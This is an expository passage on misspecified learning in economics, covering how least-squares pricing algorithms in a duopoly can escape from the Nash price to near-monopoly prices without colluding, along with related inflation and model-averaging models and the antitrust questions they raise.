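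In another of their examples, even the action frequencies never settle. An agent has three actions, each of which makes a different outcome more likely, but it believes that its actions have no effect. Whenever one outcome seems most likely, the agent switches to the next action in a fixed order. The only equilibrium is to take each action a third of the time, but the dynamics push the frequencies away from it. Esponda and colleagues prove that the frequencies almost surely follow a permanent cycle. Because the gain keeps falling, each cycle takes longer than the last by a roughly constant factor.

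Convergence is easier to guarantee when a single number summarises the agent's belief. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021), in *Convergence in models of misspecified learning*, consider an agent with a normal prior who can choose from a continuous range of actions. After the t-th outcome, the agent infers what the unknown quantity must have been and moves its average belief roughly 1/t of the way towards that value. They prove that beliefs converge with probability 1 to a point where the average surprise is zero and near which small deviations shrink. Cycles are impossible because the average belief moves smoothly along a line. There may be several such points, however, and in their macroeconomic application, early observations determine whether an agent becomes permanently too optimistic or too pessimistic.

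### Which equilibria are stable

For agents with finitely many actions, *Limit Points of Endogenous Misspecified Learning* (Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack, 2020) identifies equilibria that learning can reach. An equilibrium action is uniformly strict if it is the only best action under every best-fitting belief. The probability that an agent settles on such an action can be made as close to 1 as desired by starting the agent's belief close enough to a best fit. Taking the action produces data that keep the belief close, and small changes in belief don't change the action. If the agent thinks that its actions don't affect outcomes, it has some chance of settling on the action from any initial belief that rules out nothing in its model.

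Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii study beliefs instead of actions in *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning*. Their method compares how well two parameter values predict the data. If one predicts sufficiently better than the other throughout some range of beliefs, a suitable power of the odds in favour of the worse one can't rise on average within that range. Convergence then follows from standard results about such sequences.

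Their method shows that a tiny misspecification can have large effects. Suppose an agent's ability is either 0.2 or 0.6, and its chance of success is its effort times its ability plus a base rate of 0.30. The agent believes the base rate is 0.29. It makes an effort only to learn about its ability, so its effort falls towards zero as it becomes certain. If its ability is really 0.2 and its effort has dropped to 0.025, its true chance of success is 0.305. The agent would expect 0.295 if it believed its ability was 0.2, and exactly 0.305 if it believed its ability was 0.6. It can't settle on the truth, because the closer it gets, the more its data favour the higher ability. The same happens however small the error in the base rate is.

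There are fewer results for several learners. Cuimin Ba and Alice Gindin proved convergence for two overconfident players in a game where each player's effort raises the return to the other's. A little overconfidence can make both better off, much as both firms in the duopoly earn more if they underestimate the demand slope. Takeshi Murooka and Yuichi Yamamoto extended the differential-inclusion method to games and to continuous actions. In their model, players see a shared outcome but not each other's actions, which they infer by calculating the Nash equilibrium for their current beliefs. Esponda and Pouzo report that in this setting, even with an arbitrarily small misspecification, the probability that beliefs stay near the truth is zero. In later work, Murooka and Yamamoto give conditions under which learning has zero probability of converging to an unstable steady state, including when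 the noise is normal.

### From Bayesian learners to regressions

Most of these theorems concern Bayesians, while the duopolists run regressions. But in a linear model, if a Bayesian firm has a normal prior over the coefficients and assumes normal errors with a known, fixed variance, its posterior mean follows recursive least squares exactly, with starting values given by the prior. The firm needs only this mean to set its price.

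Heidhues and colleagues' updating rule therefore has the same form as the rule used by a firm that estimates only its intercept, but they prove convergence only for a single learner. Kaji and colleagues' result applies to a single least-squares firm that never experiments, uses a gain of 1/t and has normally distributed noise in its sales.

The results for finitely many actions apply less directly. Esponda and colleagues' method probably works for least-squares firms that choose from a grid of prices, because with a gain of 1/t the firms' coefficients are close to the best fit for the prices charged so far. Fudenberg and colleagues' stability theorem doesn't apply when prices vary continuously, because any change in belief then changes the price. In that case, stability depends on the eigenvalues of the mean dynamics.

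Bayesian beliefs can also keep changing even when the process generating the data is fixed. If the observer of the fair coin considers only 0.25 and 0.75 as probabilities of heads, both fit equally well, and the observer swings forever between near certainty of one and near certainty of the other. This can't happen in a linear regression whose coefficients are unrestricted or limited to ranges, because all its best fits make the same forecasts at the prices the firm charges, so the data can't be used to tell them apart.

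None of the convergence theorems covers a constant gain, because they rely on each new observation counting for less than the one before, as it does for a Bayesian who believes the coefficients are fixed.

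## Recurrent departures from the Nash price

The mean dynamics pull firms with the reaction-function model back towards the Nash price, but they describe only the average movement of beliefs when the gain is very small. At a gain of 0.01, the estimated slope occasionally moves far enough from zero to cause a large change in both firms' prices. Over a few thousand periods, these changes are much easier to notice than the stability of the Nash price. Economists call a rare, fast movement away from a stable equilibrium an escape, a term from Thomas Sargent's 1999 work on American inflation.

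### The simulated prices

Cho and Williams simulated the running example for 10,000 periods with a gain of 0.01. Their firms average the constant model and the reaction-function model, usually with nearly all the weight on the second. Prices hover around 0.77 for a while. Then, within a few periods, both firms raise prices almost in unison to just under the joint-monopoly price of 1.667. Over the same periods, both perceived slopes climb from about zero to about one.

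Prices fall back toward the Nash price more slowly and less regularly than they rise. Both firms keep their prices high for a while, trimming them slightly. One firm then makes a larger cut, part of the way to the Nash price. The other waits, then undercuts it with a price close to Nash. Which firm cuts first is random. In a simulation where both firms used only the reaction-function model, firm 2 cut first around period 1,000 and firm 1 did so around period 3,100. If the firms repriced every hour, these episodes would be about three months apart.

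The size of the experiments in these simulations is uncertain. The caption to the first price plot gives a variance of 0.0025 (σ = 0.05), but the text gives a "stand deviation σ² = 0.025", which could mean a standard deviation or a variance of 0.025. In December 2025, the EconPapers listing for Cho and Williams still showed only the March 2024 version, so no later text resolves the discrepancy. However, the mechanism makes a variance of 0.025 unlikely.

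### One product of shocks in two regressions

The firms draw their experiments independently, so it seems odd that their beliefs should jump together. The explanation lies in the update rule. Near the Nash price, the random part of the change in firm 1's slope is

gain × e_1 e_2/σ²,

and for firm 2, with the roles swapped, it is the same number. Each firm runs its own regression and never sees the other's, but both regressions measure the covariance of the same two price series. If the experiments happen to agree in sign more often than usual, both firms come to believe that the other follows, and they do so in the same periods and to the same extent.

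This doesn't happen under the constant model, where firm 1's estimate moves with e_2 and firm 2's with e_1, so the random parts of their updates are independent.

### When the slope grows by itself

A shared error in the slopes would normally die out. It can grow instead because the firms act on it. Suppose that both firms have the same small positive slope s, while the average of their recorded prices is still the Nash price p_N. Each firm's fitted line then passes through the point where both prices equal p_N, so its intercept is (1 − s)p_N. Putting this into the pricing formula and subtracting p_N shows how far each firm's intended price is above the old average:

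D = C s p_N/(2(B − C s)).

Both firms now charge p_N + D plus an experiment. The product of their deviations from p_N averages D², since the experiments are independent, and the square of either firm's deviation averages D² + σ². A line through the old average that fits these new observations therefore has the slope

D²/(D² + σ²).

The perceived slope rises if this is larger than s. Substituting for D turns the condition into

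C²p_N² s(1 − s) > 4σ²(B − C s)²,

and for small s this is approximately

s > 4σ²B²/(C²p_N²).

At σ = 0.05 the threshold is 0.034. Below it, the experiments dominate the data and show that the two prices are unrelated. Above it, the firms' joint price rise dominates, and each firm interprets its rival's increase as a response to its own price.

The gain alone gives the estimated slope a standard deviation of about 0.07, twice the threshold. But the threshold is somewhat too low, because the calculation holds the average price at Nash. Cho and Williams justify this by saying that the average moves on a slower time scale than the slopes, but in recursive least squares both have the same gain. As the recorded average approaches the new price, the gap between them, which drives the slope's growth, shrinks. In a numerical solution of the full mean dynamics, with everything except the slopes starting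 at its equilibrium value, the slopes have to start at roughly 0.065 to keep growing, which is still within one standard deviation of zero.

If the variance were 0.025, even the lower threshold would be 0.31, more than four standard deviations from zero. The average wait for an escape would then be hundreds of thousands of periods, so a simulation of 10,000 periods would probably show none. The caption's variance of 0.0025 fits the plots much better. A standard deviation of 0.025, which gives a threshold of 0.009, would also fit.

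The table shows how the growth speeds up, assuming σ = 0.05, a gain of 0.01, and recorded prices with the same mean and variance as at the Nash price.

| Perceived slope of both firms | Intended price | Average change in the slope per period |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.775 | −0.0001 |
| 0.034 | 0.779 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.798 | +0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.832 | +0.011 |
| 0.5 | 0.976 | +0.081 |

The random part of the change in slope has a standard deviation of 0.01 in any one period, so at a slope of 0.1 chance can still bring the firms back to Nash. By 0.2, the average change is as large as this random part, and the slope takes only about a dozen more periods to pass 0.5. The change accelerates because recursive least squares divides by the variance of the firm's past prices, which is tiny after a long spell near Nash. A price of 0.976 is about four standard deviations from those past prices, so a few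 such observations can tilt the fitted line.

Escapes from the Nash price are always upward. If both slopes drift below zero, both firms lower their prices together. A joint fall affects the regression in the same way as a joint rise, because D² is positive in both cases, so it pushes the slopes back up towards zero.

### Why prices stop near 1.667 and then fall

When two prices make the same large move, the line that fits them has a slope close to 1. If that line passes through a point where the two prices are equal, its intercept is close to zero. A firm that believes in this line expects its rival to match every price, so it faces the same choice as a cartel and charges the joint-monopoly price, whatever its price was before. The firms don't search for this price or know that it maximises their combined profit.

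The slope stops growing slightly below 1, because the experiments still pull it down a little. In the calculation with a fixed average price, it stops at 0.997 when σ = 0.05, which corresponds to a price of 1.66. Cho and Williams likewise find that the mean dynamics turn back just before reaching the joint-monopoly belief, and that they get closer to it when the experiments are smaller.

Once prices stop rising, they vary only through the firms' experiments, which should bring the slope back to zero. At first the experiments have little effect, because the data still include the jump. The high prices last because the firms discount those data slowly. With half the weight on prices near 0.77 and half on prices near 1.67, the variance of a firm's recorded prices is about 0.2, compared with 0.0025 near Nash, so the pull on the slope is only an eightieth of its usual strength. After 600 periods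 at the high price, the pull is back to a little over half its usual strength.

The cuts are staggered because a difference between the firms' slopes also tends to grow. Suppose firm 1's slope falls slightly below firm 2's. Firm 1 lowers its price, sees that firm 2 hasn't followed, and lowers its slope further. Firm 2 sees its rival's price fall while its own is unchanged, so it mostly lowers its intercept. It then trims its own price a little, which makes the two prices seem to be falling together and can even raise its slope for a time. In the simulations, the slopes come down unevenly, with temporary reversals. The rise requires an unusual run of shocks, but the mean dynamics drive the fall, and shocks only determine which firm cuts first.

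### The cheapest way to escape

Large-deviation theory estimates the probability of events too rare to study through averages. Its basic idea is that a rare event can happen in many ways, but nearly always happens in the most likely one. To find out how often beliefs escape, one therefore looks for the most likely sequence of shocks that would push them out.

The constant model allows an exact answer. Suppose that, over some stretch of time, the rival's experiments average v instead of zero. If the experiments are normally distributed, the probability of such an average over n periods is roughly exp(−nv²/(2σ²)). At a gain of λ, a stretch of length T on the time scale of the mean dynamics takes n = T/λ periods, so the probability is roughly

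exp(−(1/λ) × Tv²/(2σ²)).

The factor multiplying 1/λ measures how unlikely the push is. When the push varies over time and affects both firms, this factor is the integral of (v_1² + v_2²)/(2σ²) over time. Let S be the smallest value of this integral over all paths from the equilibrium to the edge of some region. As the gain falls, λ times the logarithm of the average waiting time approaches S, so the waiting time grows roughly like exp(S/λ).

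Halving the gain squares the exponential factor. If S were 0.03, for example, the factor would be roughly 20 at a gain of 0.01, 400 at 0.005 and 160,000 at 0.0025.

For the constant model, the cost of moving the two firms' estimates to distances z_1 and z_2 from the Nash price works out as

S = (z_1² + z_2² − (C/B)z_1 z_2)/σ².

The most likely route to any given point is the reverse of the path by which the mean dynamics would bring beliefs back from it. At each moment along this route, the shocks have to push twice as hard as the mean dynamics pull. Because of the last term in the formula, the firms are more likely to make errors in the same direction than in opposite directions. Upward and downward errors are equally likely, so this model has no tendency to escape towards high prices.

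The reaction-function model has no such formula. Each firm has two coefficients and two changing entries in its second-moment matrix, so Cho and Williams had to search numerically through eight dimensions for the most likely escape path. The farther beliefs move from the equilibrium, the less likely the required shocks are, up to the edge of the region where the mean dynamics pull beliefs back. Beyond that edge, the mean dynamics carry beliefs outwards without further unlikely shocks. Such shocks are needed again only to move beliefs further once they are near the joint-monopoly belief. A small escape is therefore very likely to become a large one, which explains why the simulated jumps are all of similar size.

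### Smaller experiments, more escapes

Changing the size of the experiments has opposite effects in the two models. In the constant model, the cost is inversely proportional to σ², so halving σ quadruples it. In the reaction-function model, the random part of the slope doesn't depend on σ, but the threshold is proportional to σ².

The table gives the exponent S/λ at a gain of 0.01. For the constant model, it is the exponent for both firms to overestimate each other's price by 0.01, which would raise their own prices by only 0.0035. For the reaction-function model, it is the exponent for both slopes to reach the threshold with the average price held at Nash, based on the approximation that the cost of a shared slope s is s². (The firms have to go somewhat further to escape, so the last column is a little too low.)

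| σ | Constant model: exponent for an error of 0.01 | Reaction-function model: threshold slope | Reaction-function model: exponent for reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 130 | 0.001 | under 0.001 |
| 0.025 | 21 | 0.009 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 5.2 | 0.034 | 0.12 |
| 0.158 (variance 0.025) | 0.5 | 0.31 | 9.4 |

An exponent far below 1 means that reaching the threshold isn't rare. At σ = 0.01, the firms would rarely stay near the Nash price for long. The shrinking threshold is enough to explain this, without the weakening pull that Cho and Williams describe.

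Large experiments prevent escapes. When the average price is held at the Nash level, the condition for growth has no solution once σ exceeds about 0.25, because no joint price rise is big enough to stand out from the noise. But experiments of that size would cost each firm 0.06 per period, a tenth of its profit at the Nash price. A firm that shrinks its experiments to save money unknowingly makes escapes more likely.

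### Escapes in other models

The economists who developed this theory wanted to explain inflation. Cho, Williams and Sargent (2002), in *Escaping Nash Inflation*, study a government that dislikes both inflation and unemployment and estimates the relation between them by regression. In their model, unemployment is

u − θ(actual inflation − expected inflation) + noise,

and the public correctly expects whatever inflation the government intends. As in Esponda and Pouzo's example, the government wrongly believes that higher intended inflation lowers average unemployment. Take θ = 1 and u = 5, and let the government use a regression with no lags. Its only self-confirming equilibrium has inflation at 5, the Nash outcome. A government that could commit itself in advance would choose zero and have the same unemployment.

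The escape works much as it does in the duopoly. Suppose that an unusual run of shocks changes the government's estimated slope from −1 to −0.8, with its line still passing through the point where inflation and unemployment are both 5. The government now thinks that inflation does less to reduce unemployment, and cuts intended inflation to 4.4. The public expects the cut, so unemployment stays at 5 on average. The new data make the estimated line even flatter, and the government cuts again until inflation is near zero. After that, inflation varies only because of random errors in controlling it. The public can't anticipate these errors, so they affect unemployment, and the government gradually relearns the slope of −1 and returns to high inflation.

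Cho and colleagues describe the government as being in an "experimentation trap". At the Nash outcome, it never changes inflation enough to find out that intended inflation doesn't reduce unemployment. During an escape, inflation changes enough for the government to learn this. Both the government and the duopolists do better when they escape, but the government does so because its belief about what its policy can achieve becomes more accurate, while the duopolists come to believe something false.

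These models differ from older ones in which learners jump between several stable equilibria. George Evans and Seppo Honkapohja described such jumps in 1993, in a model whose equilibria had different inflation rates. After a jump, beliefs can stay near the new equilibrium until the next unusual run of shocks, whereas in a model with only one equilibrium the mean dynamics eventually bring them back.

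Escapes can also occur with a single firm. Williams analyses a monopolist that estimates its demand curve while both its costs and its demand fluctuate. Its price repeatedly shoots up and then drifts back if the cost and demand shocks are correlated, but not if they are independent. In the duopoly, escapes occur even with independent shocks, because the product of the two experiments enters both regressions. Williams also studies an asset market where large swings in beliefs occur, but without the regular pattern and size of the monopolist's escapes. The same mathematics applies to both cases, so a model can have escape dynamics without having prominent escapes.

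Janjgava and Slobodyan find escapes among firms that choose quantities. Their two firms sell the same good at a price of a − bQ, where Q is total output, and each estimates the demand curve from the market price and its own output. With a = b = 1 and no costs, each firm produces 1/3 at the Nash equilibrium and would produce 1/4 in a cartel. If both firms happen to cut output by the same amount at the same time, the price rises by twice that amount. A firm that attributes the whole rise to its own cut will believe that the price is 1 − 2 times its output. Given that belief, its best output is the cartel output of 1/4.

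Janjgava and Slobodyan find more scope for this kind of implicit coordination when the two firms have more information in common. Cartel-like periods are also easier to maintain when the random shocks to each firm's output are smaller. These periods end in a price war once the average price falls below what the firms forecast. In the standard theory, which Edward Green and Robert Porter published in 1984, firms start a price war when the price drops below a trigger level that is part of their strategy, and in equilibrium only a demand shock can cause such a drop. Janjgava and Slobodyan's firms have no agreed trigger, and their price wars occur without demand shocks.

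Martin Ellison and Andrew Scott's *Learning and price volatility in duopoly models of resource depletion* (2013) has two firms selling a resource that will run out. According to Janjgava and Slobodyan, who discuss its 2009 version, beliefs there also escape from the Nash equilibrium towards cooperation, mainly because the resource is scarce. Janjgava and Slobodyan's own market has no such scarcity, so learning alone must be enough to cause escapes. However, most of these models share much of their mathematics and several authors. They show that escapes are possible in theory, but not that any actual price rise was an escape.

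### Smaller gains and more firms

Escapes affect the prices that customers pay while firms are learning, even though they disappear in the limit. For any fixed σ, the waiting time for an escape grows exponentially as the gain falls, and firms with a gain of 1/t should eventually stop escaping altogether. Cho and Williams accept this, and it would be a decisive objection if the only question were where learning ends up. A constant gain is also reasonable here, because the rival's behaviour does drift.

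In practice, however, the gain matters a lot. At σ = 0.05, cutting the gain from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces the standard deviation of the slope from 0.07 to 0.02. The 0.065 needed for an escape is then about three standard deviations away. The high prices in the simulations therefore depend on small experiments and on firms with fairly short memories, about 100 periods.

Even a gain of 1/t may not prevent escapes from the Nash price if the experiments fade. With this gain, the random error in the estimated slope shrinks like 1/√t, while the threshold for an escape shrinks in proportion to the variance of the experiments. If that variance falls faster than 1/√t, the threshold falls faster than the error, and escapes should become easier over time. This fits Wu and Zeevi's simulations, in which most pairs of firms whose experiments faded on the same schedule ended up above the Nash price.

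The other objection is that most markets have more than two firms. Cho and Williams say that their approach explains why escapes vanish as the number of firms increases, and the shared product of shocks suggests a reason. Suppose that each of n firms regresses its rivals' average price on its own price, and that demand depends on that average in the same way as before. With three firms, the random part of firm 1's slope depends on e_1(e_2 + e_3)/2 and firm 2's on e_2(e_1 + e_3)/2. They share only the product e_1 e_2, and their correlation is 1/2. With n firms, the correlation is 1/(n − 1), and the average slope across the market has a standard deviation of

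√(λ/(n(n − 1))).

At a gain of 0.01, this is 0.07 for two firms, 0.04 for three, 0.02 for five and 0.01 for ten. The threshold doesn't change with the number of firms. With ten firms and σ = 0.05, the average slope would need to be about six standard deviations above zero, so escapes would practically never happen. Smaller experiments would lower the threshold and might make escapes possible again.

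*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* reaches a similar conclusion for other algorithms. It finds that prices set by most practical bandit algorithms converge to competitive levels. Prices stay higher only in very specific, symmetric set-ups, and even there the effect vanishes as sellers are added. The paper concludes that people often overstate the risk of algorithmic collusion. Cho and Williams's duopoly is also quite special and symmetric, since its two identical firms use the same models and the same gain. It is a better guide to what could happen in a market with two dominant sellers than to what usually happens in online retail.

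### What parallel price rises can prove

In Cho and Williams's model, two firms can raise their prices together to the cartel level, hold them there and then fall into a price war without colluding. An observer might infer collusion from this pattern, and Cho and Williams built the model to test that inference. The firms don't communicate or make agreements. They ignore future profits, so threats can't deter them, and their algorithms store too little information to carry out a threat. Cho and Williams adopt the economist Joseph Harrington's definition of collusion, which requires strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for cutting prices, and neither firm has such a strategy.

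Parallel price rises therefore don't prove collusion, even when a price war follows, but they may still be a good reason to investigate. Cho and Williams go further and say that an outsider can't conclude that firms learn to collude, even if outcomes look highly collusive. That is right if the outsider sees only prices. Someone who can examine or run the algorithms can find out much more, and Cho and Williams mention inside information about the algorithm as evidence that would help.

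An investigator could test for punishment by forcing one firm to cut its price for a single period, as Calvano and colleagues did with their algorithms. If both duopolists have settled at 1.667 with a slope of 1, and firm 1 is made to charge 1.083 once, firm 2 lowers its next intended price by only 0.007, provided its experiment is zero in that period. Firm 1 reacts much more strongly, because its rival didn't follow the cut. If firm 1's recorded prices had otherwise varied only through experiments, this observation would take its slope from 1 to about −0.4, and it would go on charging about 1.03. A firm that used punishment would instead cut its price sharply in response to its rival's cut and later return to the high price. The test is better at ruling out punishment than at proving it, since den Boer and colleagues found that non-collusive algorithms can also produce a joint cut and recovery.

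Other models also produce high prices without threats. Baek and colleagues obtain them when firms leave their rivals out of the regression, and *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) finds that strategies containing no threats can lead to near-monopoly prices. Such prices pose a problem for competition law. In Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025), the economist Mallesh Pai says that without a threat or an agreement, a regulator can hardly object just because prices "feel wrong".

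American antitrust law generally requires proof of an agreement, so firms that only watch and match each other's prices don't break it. Fisher (2025) reports no consensus on whether existing law can deal with algorithms that learn to charge high prices on their own. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, argues that it can. In Sethi's view, courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because no workable rule could prohibit it without producing errors, but the assumptions behind this tolerance don't hold for algorithms.

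Sethi's argument about tacit collusion, even if right, may not apply to the duopoly, because its firms aren't coordinating even tacitly. A ban on sharing data wouldn't cover them either. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, which Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in early 2024, focuses on algorithms that use competitors' non-public data, whereas these firms need only the prices their rivals have already charged. To protect customers in such a market, a regulator would have to look at how the firms form their estimates. Without having to prove collusion, it could make escapes rarer by requiring longer memories and larger independent experiments, or remove their cause by forbidding firms to treat a rival's price as a response to their own.

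## Agents that choose between models

The firms discussed so far each kept a single model, even when their data contradicted it. A real firm could run several models side by side and drop those that do badly. This may not eliminate the misspecified models, because the firm's choice of model affects prices, and the firm uses those prices to judge its models.

### Mixing two recommended prices

Cho and Williams give each firm both the constant model and the reaction-function model. Each period the firm works out the best price under each, b⁰ and b¹, and intends to charge

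(1 − w)b⁰ + w b¹,

where w is its weight on the reaction-function model. Once it has seen the rival's price, it calculates what each recommended price would have earned against that price, and updates a running average of profit for each model. If the reaction-function model has the higher average, w moves a fraction λ of the remaining distance towards 1. Otherwise it moves the same fraction of the way towards 0. The size of the lead doesn't matter. At a gain of 0.01, a weight of 0.5 passes 0.9 after about 160 periods in the lead, however small the lead is.

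To compare the models, Cho and Williams also simulated firms that each stick to one of them.

| Firm 1's model | Firm 2's model | Firm 1's average profit | Firm 2's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 0.5913 | 0.5913 |
| Constant | Reaction-function | 0.5909 | 0.5911 |
| Reaction-function | Constant | 0.5911 | 0.5909 |
| Reaction-function | Reaction-function | 0.6796 | 0.6796 |

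Two firms that both use the reaction-function model earn more than the Nash profit of 0.5917 because their prices repeatedly jump together. Their average profit equals what they would earn by charging the joint-monopoly price about 36 per cent of the time and the Nash price otherwise. A firm gains nothing if it is the only one using the model, because prices jump together only when both firms respond.

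Suppose a firm must pick one model for good, and its rival uses the reaction-function model with probability q. Picking the reaction-function model gains the firm 0.6796 − 0.5909 = 0.0887 if the rival uses it too, and loses 0.5913 − 0.5911 = 0.0002 if the rival doesn't. It therefore pays when

0.0887q > 0.0002(1 − q),

or when q is above about 0.2 per cent. (Cho and Williams report gaps of 0.0885 and 0.0004, which measure the effect of a change in the rival's model instead of the firm's own. The conclusion is the same.) The loss of 0.0002 may not even be real. At σ = 0.05, the rival's experiments alone give an average over 10,000 periods a standard error of about 0.0003.

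A rival that gives the reaction-function model a weight of 0.2 per cent behaves differently from one that has a 0.2 per cent chance of relying on it fully. The first would hardly move its price when its estimated slope changed, so the jumps would never start. If both firms give the model a weight of 0.5, their joint price rise is half as large, and the slope at which it becomes self-reinforcing increases from 0.034 to about 0.13. At a weight of 0.25, that slope is about 0.47, nearly seven standard deviations from zero. Firms that start out sceptical of the reaction-function model would therefore probably never see the profits that are supposed to persuade them to use it.

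### Does the weight tend to one?

Cho and Williams state that the weight on the reaction-function model tends to one in the long run, and that every combination of models earns the Nash profit in the limit. Both claims can be true because the rule depends only on which model's average profit is higher. If one model's average profit is 0.01 above Nash after 100 periods and 0.0001 above after 10,000, its lead vanishes but its weight still goes to one, and the firm becomes nearly certain of a model that no longer earns it anything extra.

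The proof has a gap, however. It applies to firms with a gain of 1/t whose experiments gradually shrink. Over a given stretch of periods, their beliefs escape with some fixed, small probability. Profits rise after an escape, so expected profit over the stretch is above the Nash level. Cho and Williams conclude from this that average profit is above the Nash level with probability close to one, which doesn't follow. Suppose a firm averages 0.68 over a stretch with an escape and 0.591 over one without, and 5 per cent of stretches have an escape. Its expected profit is 0.595, which is above the Nash level, but it earns less than the Nash level in 95 per cent of stretches.

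A law of large numbers would close the gap if each stretch contained many separate escapes. Adding more periods doesn't ensure this, because with a gain of 1/t beliefs also move less in each period. The claim about profits could still be true when experiments fade quickly, since escapes should then become common instead of rare, but that would need a different proof. (The proof also assumes that the weight always stays below some bound that is itself less than one. Taken literally, this rules out a weight that tends to one.)

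A more serious problem is what the firm compares. Under the published rule, it evaluates both recommended prices against the same rival price, and the constant model usually wins that comparison. Suppose both firms have raised their prices to p, while the constant model still recommends the Nash price p_N. The best reply to p is p_N + 0.35(p − p_N). The constant model's recommendation is too low by 0.35(p − p_N), and the reaction-function model's is too high by 0.65(p − p_N). Lost profit is B times the square of the error, so the constant model comes out ahead by

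0.3(p − p_N)².

At the joint-monopoly price, following the constant model would have earned 1.075 and following the reaction-function model 0.833. The gap widens as the constant model adjusts to the rival's new price, until following it would earn 1.174. A firm that followed the rule as written should therefore shift weight towards the constant model during a high-price episode, which would help bring prices back to the Nash level.

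In the simulations the weight instead stays close to one, except while the firms are cutting their prices. This is probably because Cho and Williams took the constant model's profit from a separate simulated market in which both firms use that model. Their plot of the constant model's estimates covers a high-price episode, yet the estimates stay near 0.77, and an average of the rival's actual prices could not have stayed there. The proof likewise sets the constant model's profit equal to the Nash profit. A firm in a single market cannot make this comparison. It can see that undercutting a rival at 1.667 would have raised its profit today, but not that the rival would have learned to charge less if the firm had been undercutting all along.

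So the profit table gives someone who chooses a firm's software once a good reason to prefer the reaction-function model. But it doesn't show that a firm comparing the two models period by period would come to prefer it.

### When several wrong models survive

Firms may also have to choose among models that are all wrong. Branch and Evans (2006), in *Intrinsic heterogeneity in expectation formation*, study producers who must decide on output before they know the price. If they expect a high price they produce more, and this lowers the price. Two observable demand shocks, z_1 and z_2, help to predict it, but each producer's regression has room for only one. Measured from its average, the price is

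p = c_1z_1 + c_2z_2 − f × (average forecast) + noise,

where f is the strength of the feedback from forecasts to the price.

In a misspecification equilibrium, each regression has the coefficient that fits best, and the shares of producers using each regression are consistent with the average profits that result. Suppose that the shocks are uncorrelated and equally variable, and that a share n of producers uses z_1. They forecast the price with its actual coefficient on z_1, so this coefficient must equal c_1 minus fn times itself, which gives

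c_1/(1 + fn).

The coefficient on z_2 is likewise c_2/(1 + f(1 − n)). The regression whose shock has the larger coefficient earns more.

With f = 2, c_1 = 1.5 and c_2 = 1, both regressions remain in use, even if producers respond to the slightest difference in profit. If everyone used z_1, its coefficient would drop to 0.5 while that of z_2 stayed at 1, so a producer would earn more by switching to z_2. Profits are equal when 70 per cent use z_1 and 30 per cent use z_2, with both coefficients at 0.625. If c_1 were 4 instead, z_1 would remain the better predictor even with everyone using it, so only that regression would remain in use.

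The producers use both shocks between them, but only some take any given shock into account. The price therefore reacts more strongly to each shock than it would under rational expectations, where the coefficients would be 0.5 and 0.333.

Branch and Evans find that producers can learn this equilibrium if they estimate coefficients by least squares and judge each regression by its average profit over the whole sample. If they weight recent profits heavily, they can keep switching rapidly between regressions.

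The result depends on negative feedback, but the price duopoly has positive feedback, because a firm that expects a higher price charges more. Branch and Evans leave positive feedback for later work but note that it can produce several equilibria. In their formula with c_1 = c_2 = 1 and f = −0.35, which is the duopoly's feedback with the sign reversed, if everyone used z_1, its coefficient would rise to 1.54 and z_1 would remain the better choice. The same is true of z_2. In the duopoly's profit table, too, a firm does best by using the same model as its rival, if the difference of 0.0002 is real.

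### When the less stable model wins

With positive feedback, a wrong model can also displace one that would have led to the right answer. Cho and Kasa (2017), in *Gresham's Law of Model Averaging*, study an asset whose price depends on dividends and on the forecast of its future price. One forecaster believes the relation between dividends and price is constant, and estimates it with a gain that falls like 1/t. The other believes it drifts, and uses a constant gain. A policymaker averages the two forecasts and updates the weights by Bayes' rule, according to how well each model has predicted prices. The relation is in fact constant, and the first forecaster would learn it if the second were absent.

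Suppose the first forecaster's estimate is correct and the second's is too high by x. If the second has weight w, the policymaker's estimate is too high by wx. This shifts the actual relation by 0.95wx, where 0.95 is the discount factor (0.96) times the persistence of dividends (0.99). The first forecaster is now wrong by 0.95wx and the second by (1 − 0.95w)x. The second is closer to the truth whenever w is above 0.53, because the policymaker's reliance on a forecaster who believes in drift has then caused enough drift to make that forecaster more accurate.

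Below 0.53 the constant-coefficient model predicts better, so the policymaker could end up almost certain of either model. Rare runs of shocks favor the drifting-coefficient model because they push the constant-coefficient estimate away from its correct value. That estimate recovers slowly, while the drifting-coefficient model's estimate adapts at once and the model gains weight. Cho and Kasa prove that as the assumed drift becomes small, the share of time the policymaker spends almost certain of the drifting-coefficient model approaches one.

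This can take a long time. Cho and Kasa (2016), a draft of the same paper, simulates the two models for 2,000 periods, starting them with equal weight. The drifting model finished ahead in over 80 per cent of runs when the assumed drift was very small, and in about 60 per cent when it was fifty times larger. Once the policymaker relies on the drifting model, the larger drift nearly doubles the variance of prices, while the smallest adds only 13 per cent.

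Estimating the gain directly doesn't necessarily remove the problem. In a simpler model with constant dividends, Cho and Kasa ask which gain gives one agent the best forecasts when everyone else uses a given gain. They find a stable Nash equilibrium with a gain between 0.10 and 0.15, where no agent would forecast better by assuming less drift.

Their proposed remedy is to test models one at a time. The policymaker keeps a model until it fails a statistical test, then picks again at random. In theory, the policymaker uses each model half the time as the assumed drift vanishes. In their simulations with larger drift, the policymaker used the constant-coefficient model most of the time.

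For two firms that only average each other's prices, the corresponding feedback is 0.35. It would have to exceed 0.5 for a belief in drift to be self-confirming, so these firms would forecast better with long memories. The reaction-function model is different because of its escapes. When prices jump to 1.667, the constant model's forecast is too low by 0.9, which is 18 times the standard deviation of the experiments. For a Bayesian who expects normal errors with that standard deviation, this one miss would divide the odds of the constant model by more than 10⁷⁰, whereas a thousand quiet periods near Nash would multiply them by only about 12.

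Firms that judged their models by forecast accuracy would therefore switch to the reaction-function model after a single escape, whereas firms that compared profits, as Cho and Williams describe, would move away from it. The reaction-function model predicts the rival's price better, but a firm that uses it sets the wrong price.

### Firms that suspect all their models

A firm might also accept that none of its models is right and price cautiously. Economists represent this as aversion to misspecification. In one common version, a firm with a single model values an action at

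the minimum over q of [expected payoff under q + κ × divergence of q from the model],

where q is any probability distribution and the divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure. The firm prepares for bad surprises but takes those far from its model less seriously. A smaller κ means that it trusts the model less.

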